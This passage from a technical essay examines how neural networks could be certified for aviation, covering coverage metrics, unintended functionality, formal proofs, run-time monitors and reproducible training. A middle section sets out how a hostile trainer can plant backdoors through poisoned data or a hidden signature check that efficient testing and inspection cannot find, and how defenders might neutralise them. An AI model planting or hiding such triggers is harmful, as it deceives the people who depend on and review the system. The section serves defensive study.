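But a high score doesn't mean the tests are good. In the warning network with a threshold of zero, a single test with the aircraft low and both gear and flaps up activates both units and scores 100%, but it doesn't check that the warning ever stays off. Tests T1 to T4, which check each condition separately, score only 50% because none of them activates the second unit. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that a few inputs from the training data can be enough for 100%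 neuron coverage.

Researchers responded with finer measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists more than a dozen. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give formulas for several of the best known:

| Measure | Formula | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage | sections reached / (*k* × neurons) | Each neuron's range of outputs on the training data, cut into *k* equal sections |
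| Neuron boundary coverage | (neurons above range + neurons below range) / (2 × neurons) | Outputs outside the range seen in training |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | neurons that reached the top *k* / neurons | Being among the *k* most active neurons of a layer in at least one test |

All three treat neurons one at a time. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead measures how the outputs in a layer vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons,

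NLC = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

and the total is the sum over all layers. For a single neuron, this is simply the variance of its output.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that this score can fall when testers add tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the first two tests are still in the set. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images for large image classifiers 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so developers can't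 use it to decide when to stop testing.

### An MC/DC for neurons

Sun and colleagues wanted something stricter than neuron coverage but still practical to calculate. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In sign-sign coverage, the closest of their four criteria to MC/DC, two inputs cover a pair of neurons *i* and *j* in neighbouring layers if:

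1. neuron *i* switches between active and inactive;
2. every other neuron in the same layer as *i* stays active or stays inactive;
3. neuron *j*, in the next layer, switches too.

The other criteria replace one or both switches with a large change in value. This matters because a network's answer can change without any neuron in a given layer switching.

The analogy with MC/DC is imperfect, however, because a neuron can stay active while its output changes a great deal, whereas a condition in ordinary code that stays true has not changed at all. Sun and colleagues' example of sign-sign coverage happens to show this. In it, three neurons feed a neuron in the next layer, with weights of 2, −7 and 1.

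| | Outputs of the three neurons | Sum in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.8 |
| Second input | 0, 2, 0 | −14 |

Of the two neurons, only the first switches, because the definition treats a sum of exactly zero as active and so counts the second as active throughout. The next neuron also switches, so the first neuron's effect on it counts as covered. But the first neuron accounts for only 0.8 of the fall in the next neuron's sum, and the second for the other 14. If the second neuron had stayed at zero, that sum would have fallen only to zero, and the next neuron would not have switched. The pair therefore meets the criterion without showing that the first neuron can change the next one on its own.

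Sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of computation for large networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) left it out of its comparison of coverage measures because the computation required grows roughly with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

These measures could replace code coverage only if a higher score meant better tests. Li and colleagues (2019) gave an early reason to doubt this in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. A search that alters images to reach new sections of that space is therefore likely to find adversarial examples wherever it looks, so finding them doesn't show that coverage helped.

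In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues measured how neuron coverage correlates with three desirable properties of test sets. They added a term to two standard algorithms for generating adversarial examples. The term rewards even activity across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks. They calculated 64 correlations for each property.

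| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Looks more natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Spreads more evenly over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Some decline in the number of errors found is to be expected, because requiring an algorithm to raise coverage restricts its search for errors. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using coverage as a target than against measuring it on tests chosen for other reasons.

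In the same year, Yan, Tao and colleagues tested whether higher coverage leads to better networks. They altered training images, kept the misclassified ones that raised coverage, and added them to the training data in stages, retraining the network on the enlarged set each time. The network's robustness to adversarial examples did not improve steadily as coverage rose.

Yang and colleagues repeated this experiment with more networks and, for comparison, also retrained them on misclassified images that did not raise coverage. On 11 measures related to robustness, the images that raised coverage gave no significant advantage, with *p*-values between 0.08 and 0.49. One set may still be better than the other, since some of those *p*-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05. But attacks that directly searched for errors using the network's gradients caused significantly more misclassifications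 than the coverage-driven search (*p* < 0.001).

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage reflects errors in language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added altered copies, using either copies the model still classified correctly or copies it misclassified. The increase in coverage differed by only about 0.3 percentage points on average, though the misclassified copies should have raised it much more if coverage reflected errors. In one group of models, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with the correctly classified copies and 22.1 points with the misclassified ones, so most of the gain came from adding new texts of any kind.

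Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it was higher for the original, varied texts than for sets made by slightly changing a few of them, as Ren and colleagues expected. Kim and colleagues dispute this kind of ranking. They made noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs until they had as many images as the full test set. The distribution of activity inside the network stayed close to that of the full set, about 190 times closer than when all 100 photographs came from a single cluster. A person would call the noisy copies repetitive, but the activity they produce in the network may still be varied.

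### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they do not claim it is useless. They point out that code coverage may not correlate with fault detection in ordinary software either. Kim and colleagues argue that high coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different things. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a fault usually covers less code than a broad set of tests that all pass. Kim and colleagues still regard finding faults as the ultimate purpose of a coverage measure, and recommend comparing measures on many kinds of fault, not only adversarial examples.

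They also found that harmless alterations can make useful tests. They created 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network and counted how many each set of images exposed. Ordinary test images exposed 44, while images with small adversarial changes that had not altered the original network's answers exposed 46, perhaps because the changes moved them closer to the point where the network's answer changes. The equal gains Ren and colleagues measured are therefore less damaging than they look, although their harmless changes were random misspellings and word changes.

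The main remaining argument for these measures is that they can guide a program that generates tests. Pei and colleagues' tool alters an image both to make several networks disagree and to activate a neuron that has not yet been active. In three runs with images of digits, adding the second aim reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. But the altered images lay 7% to 30% farther from the originals, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity. Distance is a weak measure of diversity, because damaging an image more also increases it, and Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher coverage usually went with less natural images.

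Yang and colleagues' results give better support. After they retrained networks to resist gradient-based attacks, the networks were less accurate than before on the images from the coverage-driven search. The search therefore finds failures that retraining against the more efficient gradient-based attacks doesn't fix. It isn't clear how much of this is due to coverage and how much to the way the search alters images. Yan et al. (2020), a different group from Yan, Tao and colleagues, also found that structural coverage complements non-structural measures, which compare the network's response to a test with its responses to the training data.

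These measures do not replace structural coverage in DO-178C. There, testers first write tests from the requirements and then measure coverage, so a gap points to a problem in the tests, the requirements or the code. If a program instead generates inputs until no gap is left, full coverage shows only that the program found inputs to fill the gaps.

### Why full coverage would not reveal a missing requirement

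Even a perfect coverage criterion, under which full coverage meant the tests had exercised every distinct behavior of the network, would compare the tests only with the network that exists.

The same limit applies to ordinary code, where coverage did not reveal the take-off fault in the landing warning. Even full MC/DC doesn't reveal a condition missing from both the requirement and the code. If HLR-1 had left out the flaps and the programmer had faithfully written `return low && gear_up;`, T1, T3 and T4 would have achieved full MC/DC, and nobody would have written T2. Coverage exposed the missing requirement about parked aircraft only because the programmer had added a line for them.

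Similarly, if the requirements and the training data both leave out people on crutches, the network may have no neurons that respond to them in particular. In that case, measuring coverage would not reveal the omission, because there would be no such neurons for the tests to miss. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace presentation, lists missing requirements, insufficient data and unintended behaviour among the problems that structural coverage can't detect in a network.

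A network may also have learned behavior that no requirement describes. A perfect coverage criterion would lead testers to an input that triggers this behavior, but they would still have to decide whether the output was right without a requirement to check it against.

Reviewers can't investigate an uncovered neuron as they would an uncovered line of code. If tests never reach a line that silences a horn, a reviewer can read the line, see why someone wrote it, and keep or delete it. With an uncovered neuron, the reviewer has only a weighted sum of perhaps thousands of numbers to read. A search program may find an image that activates the neuron, but the image may not suggest any purpose. Deleting the neuron could change the output on inputs that nobody tested.

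## Showing that a network has no unintended functionality

Under DO-178C, verification has to show that the code satisfies its requirements and provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes this as showing that there are no surprises. In ordinary software, engineers look for code that nobody can explain, but a trained network has no separate piece of code for each thing it does.

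### How engineers clear ordinary software

The search for unintended functionality relies on trace links and structural coverage. Only tests based on requirements count towards coverage, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012). A test written only to reach a line would execute it without showing that any requirement called for it. *SWE-189*, part of NASA's software handbook, gives four reasons why tests may not reach some code.

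| Reason | What it means | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The code does something essential that no requirement mentions | Add the requirement and a test |
| Missing test | The requirement exists, but nobody tested it | Add the test |
| Extraneous or dead code | The code serves no requirement, and the software doesn't need it | Remove it, or justify keeping it and make sure it can't run by accident |
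| Deactivated code | The code is for another configuration | Make sure it can't run by accident |

Under DO-178C, deactivated code should also trace to requirements, and developers should design a mechanism that keeps it switched off. At Level A, they must separately verify any instructions the compiler added that don't trace directly to the source code.

The method can even expose sabotage. Suppose a hostile programmer wants the landing warning to stay silent at 312 feet and adds `if (height_ft == 312) return false;`. Coverage analysis reveals this line, just as it revealed the one about parked aircraft. A subtler programmer could change the first line of the function instead:

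```c
bool low = height_ft < 500 && height_ft != 312;
```

The four tests still pass and still achieve statement and decision coverage. MC/DC would require a test at 312 feet, and the testers would find no requirement that mentions that height. At Levels B and C, which don't require MC/DC, the team depends on a reviewer reading the line, which is easy to do.

### Why a network leaves nothing to remove

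In ordinary software, unintended behaviour comes from something identifiable, such as particular lines of code. Cofer, in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, contrasts this with learned systems, where unintended behaviour can emerge from the training data. An input unlike any in training may activate the network's units in a new combination and produce a dangerous output. Engineers can't delete the weights responsible, because those weights also produce the correct outputs.

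A reviewer of ordinary code has to show that a list of unexplained items is empty, but a reviewer of a network would have to show that the output is acceptable for every input in the domain. That requires a definition of "acceptable" and a way to cover every input. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that developers cannot guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour in operation.

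In a 2023 presentation, Cofer outlines how AS6983, a standard then in preparation for machine learning in aviation, divides the problem. Developers would examine generalisation (inputs that lie between the training examples), stability (small disturbances to an input) and robustness (inputs near the edge of the operational design domain). These categories identify where to look for bad outputs but don't separate their causes, some of which are much harder to find by testing than others.

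### Errors, shortcuts and planted behaviour

A detector that misses a pedestrian in clear daylight violates a stated requirement. Testers can catch the error if they have that image and a correct label, so the difficulty is the number of images to test.

Shortcut learning is harder to classify. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% from the other, so the hospital was a strong clue. They scored the network by the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

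| Method and test images | Score |
|---|---|
| Network, new images from the same two hospital systems | 0.931 |
| Sorting those images by hospital system alone | 0.861 |
| Network, images from a third hospital system | 0.815 |

They also showed that a network could identify the hospital system from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. Using this clue would have raised the pneumonia network's score in ordinary testing at the first two hospitals. The lower score at the third hospital doesn't prove that the network used it, because the patients and equipment there may have differed in other ways.

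The requirement "detect pneumonia" doesn't specify which parts of the image the network may use. A shortcut based on a cue that correlates with the disease therefore violates no stated requirement until one appears without the other and the output is wrong.

An attacker can also plant behaviour deliberately by poisoning the training data or interfering with training. For example, they might add pictures of pedestrians next to a particular sticker, all labelled "no pedestrian". The network then violates the requirement to detect pedestrians, but only on images with the sticker, which testers have no reason to include. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

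### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a hostile trainer can hide a backdoor from any reviewer whose work grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

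One version of the theorem applies to reviewers who test the classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The trainer treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature.
2. The trainer adds a check to the classifier that decides whether the signature is valid for the message. Anyone can run this check, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature.
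3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier gives its normal answer. If it is valid, the check overrides that answer.

Without the key, no efficient program can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so running more tests doesn't help. However, Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise the check, and a reviewer who inspects the weights might notice it.

Their other version also defeats inspection, for networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the training program draws at random and never changes. The hostile trainer runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient program, given the weights and the training data, can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of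 points in many dimensions. A similar construction for ReLU networks depends on a different hardness assumption.

A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in such a network has therefore learned nothing about whether it has a backdoor. The result also limits what can be proved about robustness. If an honest training method produced networks with no adversarial examples, a hostile trainer could produce an indistinguishable network in which every input has one. A tool that efficiently proved the honest network robust would tell the two apart, so no such tool can exist.

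The theorem on inspection does not cover most networks in use, because training normally changes all the random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with network size, so exhaustive testing or a slow but exact proof tool may still be able to check a small network.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" suggests ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The customer can supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the training ran as specified. The customer can also average the network's outputs over many noisy copies of each input, which works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. However, too much noise makes the network less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. Training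 the network a little further is a weaker defence, because a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls only the labels can't achieve the same secrecy. If training on *m* labelled examples installs a hidden rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographic.

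This is of limited use for certification, because a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger has no examples of it. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. The best protection is to control the data and the training, since inspecting the finished network may not reveal a backdoor.

### Searching for violations of a stated property

If engineers can write down a property, a proof tool can search a whole region of inputs for a violation. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each collision-avoidance advisory is safe. They then searched for cases in which their networks gave an advisory outside its safe region, and found thousands.

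Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) did something similar with a Boeing network that had already steered an aircraft in a flight test. The network had learned by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft, the intruder. They asked whether it could choose a turn that reduced the distance *d* when the aircraft were exactly 2,000 metres apart. If both fly at speed *v*, the distance changes at the rate

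ḋ = v(cos α − cos φ),

where α is the angle between the intruder's heading and the line joining the aircraft, and φ is the same angle for the network's own aircraft after its turn. The distance shrinks if φ is smaller than α.

The tool found such turns at every sampled intruder angle. Cofer summarises the result as unintended behaviour in which the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. It did always turn away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The network probably failed with incoming intruders because the simulator seldom put it in that position during training.

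The search revealed a wrong decision that the flight test had not, but it didn't show that a collision would follow. The network could turn the aircraft by at most three degrees in a second, so the analysis covered only headings within three degrees of each other, where the network's choice made a difference. At 70 metres a second, the fastest speed in training, the aircraft would come at most about 7 metres closer in the first second.

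### Explanation methods as evidence

A property search can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects. Explanation methods might, because they are meant to show what an output depended on, often with a heat map of the important parts of an image. If the heat map for a pneumonia diagnosis highlighted a hospital's label in the corner, a reviewer would know to check whether the network was relying on the label.

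Heat maps can be a poor guide to what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. This should completely change a heat map that reflects what the network learned, but the maps from some popular methods stayed almost the same. These methods were largely picking out edges in the picture, which don't depend on the network.

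In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on cues they had planted in the images. They then tried three types of explanation: heat maps, scores for human concepts, and lists of influential training examples. None reliably revealed a cue to someone who didn't already know what it was, especially a cue like a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes indicated a cue the network did not use.

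An explanation can therefore suggest an experiment, such as removing the label from the X-ray and checking whether the diagnosis changes. A heat map that looks sensible is poor evidence that the network has no shortcut.

### Comparison with a reference and limits at run time

Engineers don't need to know the cause of a bad output if they have a trusted reference for every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses the lookup table that a collision-avoidance network is meant to compress. For vertical manoeuvres, the networks agreed with the table on 97.77% of entries on average, and the system stores the table's answers for the rest. It rounds each measurement to the nearest entry before passing it to the network. The network therefore never receives an unchecked input, so even a planted trigger would have no effect. Engineers still have to assess the rounding separately, because it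 can give poor advice between entries.

Where there is no such reference, engineers can limit what the network's output can do. Cofer describes this approach for a network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Separate monitoring software estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line using GPS, conventional image processing or measured acceleration. If the aircraft is likely to stray too far, the system slows or stops it. In one demonstration, held at four in the afternoon, the developers ran a network trained only on morning images, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

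This moves the claim from the network to the system. The network may still have unintended behavior, but that behavior can't take the aircraft off the taxiway if the monitors and brakes work. The system enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down, so the network could still steer the aircraft from side to side within them. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and a safe backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, where GPS provides a separate measurement, but a monitor for missed pedestrians would have to detect pedestrians itself.

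### What a proof of absence would have to cover

In the 2023 presentation, Cofer suggests that developers may be able to show that simple networks have no unintended functionality. Such networks would have a few well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes images. Cofer proposes formal proof, mathematical reasoning and extremely dense test data as methods.

A proof covers only the properties that somebody stated. Suppose engineers prove two properties of a network for the landing warning:

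- If the aircraft is not low, the warning is off.
- If the aircraft is low and the gear is up, the warning is on.

A network that ignores the flaps satisfies both properties. They determine the output in six of the eight cases, but not in the two where the aircraft is low with its gear down. In one of those two, with the flaps up, this network wrongly stays silent.

Engineers can look for such gaps by checking whether the properties allow more than one output for any input. If no gaps remain, the properties are a complete specification, and proving that the network satisfies them rules out unintended functionality relative to that specification. Closing the gaps for a pedestrian detector would require a definition of a pedestrian, which engineers don't have.

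A proof also has to apply to the network that flies. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that proof tools check a translated copy of the network, often using exact real numbers where the deployed program rounds. Writing the property can also introduce mistakes, because the standard format needs a couple of thousand lines to state that small changes to one image must not change the answer. Newer languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let engineers write the same property in a few lines that a reviewer can check.

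## Training that yields different networks from the same requirements

A proof or a test result applies to one set of weights. If developers train the network again with the same requirements, data and program, they usually get different weights, and the new network gives different answers on some inputs.

### Where the variation comes from

A frozen neural network can be run as a fixed function, so that the same image always gives the same output. People often assume that networks are unpredictable when they run, partly because a chatbot can answer the same question in two ways. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but some variation remains even when this is switched off. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), an article about software for running language models, gives varying batch sizes as the largest cause of the remaining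 variation. A server groups requests from different users, and the size of the group changes how the program splits up its sums. An aircraft computer can avoid both causes by running the same program on one image at a time.

Training is different. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, list the main causes of variation:

- *Initial weights.* The training program starts from random numbers.
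- *Data order.* The program shuffles the examples, and the effect of each one depends on the weights that earlier examples produced.
- *Augmentation.* It randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters images to add variety.
- *Random layers.* Some networks switch off randomly chosen units during training, a technique called dropout.
- *Choice of method.* A software library may time several ways of doing a calculation and pick the fastest, which can differ from run to run.
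- *Parallel addition.* A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many parallel calculations and may add up their results in whatever order they finish.

Engineers can repeat the random choices by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. Fixing the seed doesn't fix the order of addition, and that order matters because computers round. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers:

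(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

When a computer that keeps about 16 significant digits adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, it loses the 0.1. Rounding errors in training are normally far smaller, but each one slightly changes the weights, and every later update starts from the changed weights.

### How much repeated training runs differ

Pham and colleagues trained a large image classifier 16 times on the same model of GPU, with the same data, software and seeds. Its accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, and on pictures of camels it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Those percentages match 8 and 19 correct out of 21, so the test may have contained few camels, and the range may exaggerate how much the networks differ on camels in general. When the seeds varied too, the accuracy of one small classifier ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%. Another failed almost completely in four of 16 runs, but ordinary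 testing would catch that.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested each cause separately. For each one, they trained a classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying only that cause. The networks were about 90% accurate. The last column shows how often two of them gave different answers for the same test image.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average disagreement between two networks |
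|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU calculations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. This produced nearly as much variation as changing everything at once. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three, although both networks finished at about 90%. In networks without a hidden layer, the change altered none of the test answers. For deeper networks, controlling only some of the causes of variation does little to reduce it, because any remaining difference can grow in the same way.

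The networks in the table are almost equally accurate, but they make mistakes on different images. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found the same pattern on ImageNet. They trained five networks with identical seeds, so that only the hardware and software could cause differences. Accuracy was 76.6% with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, but pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 14.7% of the test images.

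The variation was also larger for some groups than for others. In a collection of celebrity faces, men with the attribute the networks had to recognise made up only 0.8% of the data. The networks' miss rate for men varied 4.6 times as much as their overall miss rate. If pedestrian detectors behave similarly, versions with the same overall recall could differ most on people who are rare in the training data, such as wheelchair users.

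Training with many seeds and keeping the network with the highest test score does little to solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that networks from standard training runs differ little in accuracy on the wider population of images from which the test set comes. An unusually high score is therefore mostly due to luck with the particular test images.

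### The cost of reproducible training

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives exactly the same bits on different hardware.

Deterministic training can be almost as fast as normal training, depending on the network and the GPU. In Zhuang and colleagues' measurements, it took between 1.01 and 7.46 times as much GPU time, with the largest increases on the oldest GPU. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes replacing a single non-deterministic operation, which slowed training by about 1%, compared with 20–30% for the general deterministic setting. Checksums confirmed that separate runs on the same hardware produced identical weights. For large language models, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU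 Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order of addition reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic training and inference for an entire model family with "minimal performance overhead".

Reproducing results across hardware takes more computation, because chips from different makers can round differently even when they add numbers in the same order. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this extra computation for networks that calculate with 4-bit numbers. Products of such short numbers can often be summed within the computer's 24 bits of precision without rounding, in which case the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The program checks that no rounding occurs and, where it can't confirm this, recalculates the sum exactly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had identical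 weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 training steps. On AMD chips, the method made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% slower with larger inputs and up to 77.3% slower with smaller ones.

Donaghy and colleagues reproducibly trained a whole language model with 1.6 billion parameters by imposing the same order of operations and rounding rules on every type of processor. Anyone can replay a single training step on a home computer and check the result against the published one. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. That slowdown would be expensive for a leading language model, but a detector for aircraft or cars is usually much smaller, so its developer may be able to afford it.

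### Whether certification needs a reproducible build

DO-178C's configuration management requirements oblige developers to identify every item, control changes, record problems and archive the results so someone can retrieve them later. Developers must be able to copy the executable code and any parameter data files consistently for manufacture, and to regenerate them for an investigation or a modification. They must also record the build instructions and tools.

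One view is that archiving the weights is enough. Copying the archived file gives the same weights every time, and building the inference program around it is ordinary software engineering. This works if the weights count as low-level requirements or as a parameter data item, because training then happens before the part of the process that has to be repeatable, just as programmers are not expected to write the same code twice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers to focus on the static inference model under configuration control. It asks developers to qualify the training environment only if they want certification credit for it. The FAA has also objected that the draft aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed product.

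If developers instead follow Aravantinos and Diehl and treat the weights as generated code, they have to repeat the training to regenerate them. Gariel and colleagues made their aircraft detector reproducible byte for byte by switching on deterministic GPU operations and recording the version of every code repository, data set, library, GPU and driver.

Repeatable training also helps engineers find faults. A hardware glitch can silently corrupt a training run that lasts for weeks. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) explains that summary figures such as the loss are too noisy to show where two runs diverged. A bit-by-bit comparison can show where, but only if two healthy runs would be identical.

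Repeatability matters even more for claims about the training process. Suppose a developer says that the network learned only from the approved images. An auditor who repeats the training and gets the same weights has strong evidence that this is true. Repeating the training would also expose a backdoor that came from undisclosed data. An auditor who has only the archived weight file must rely on the developer's statement.

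Repeatable training is less useful for limiting the effects of a change. If engineers add 50 images of children and retrain with the same seeds, the new images alter the updates, and the one-bit experiment suggests that the new network may differ from the old one as much as if they had changed the seeds. To measure the images' effect, they would have to train several networks with the images and several without, and compare the averages. Engineers can limit this variation by continuing from the existing weights instead of starting again. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that a small change to a weight made later in training alters fewer of the final network's answers.

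An archived weight file is therefore enough for a safety case that relies on tests of the finished network, but if the case relies on how the network was produced, someone else must also be able to repeat the training.

### Differences between training and target hardware

Developers usually train on GPUs and run the network on a small embedded computer, and the same weights can give slightly different outputs on the two. One cause that Donaghy and colleagues describe is the fused multiply-add. Some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 shows the difference:

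- Rounding twice: 1.0201 becomes 1.02, and 1.02 − 1.02 = 0.
- Rounding once: 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001.

Processors also differ in whether they keep numbers extremely close to zero or replace them with zero. Developers may introduce a much larger difference by storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory and time.

In an image classifier, rounding differences usually stay tiny because the image passes through the network only once, but they matter when an output is close to a threshold. If a car brakes when confidence reaches 0.5, it will brake with a computer that outputs 0.5000001 but not with one that outputs 0.4999999. In a language model, a small difference can change one word, and every later word depends on it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a measurement in which batch size and the number and generation of GPUs changed one model's accuracy by up to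 nine percentage points.

Under EASA's objective LM-06, developers should document every transformation between training and inference and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. Gariel and colleagues recommend measuring the inference version's performance or showing that it differs from the trained version by an acceptable amount. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that under the draft ED-324/ARP6983, developers must make this comparison on the integrated system, because checks on separate software and hardware items aren't enough. Valot and colleagues require a bit-for-bit match for their helicopter network, which is stricter but means the developer doesn't have to justify a tolerance.

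### Underspecification

Reproducible training produces the same network each time from a given seed, but that is no reason to prefer that seed over another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models can behave differently in other conditions.

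Their introductory example is a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* the average length of an infection in days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the daily rate

β − 1/D.

Suppose the early data show a rate of 0.2 (the numbers here are invented). The values β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 fit, and so do β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

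1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is about 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. More data from the same early weeks would not help to choose between them.

D'Amour and colleagues then tested image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. They tested both sets on ordinary images, on strongly altered ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

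| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

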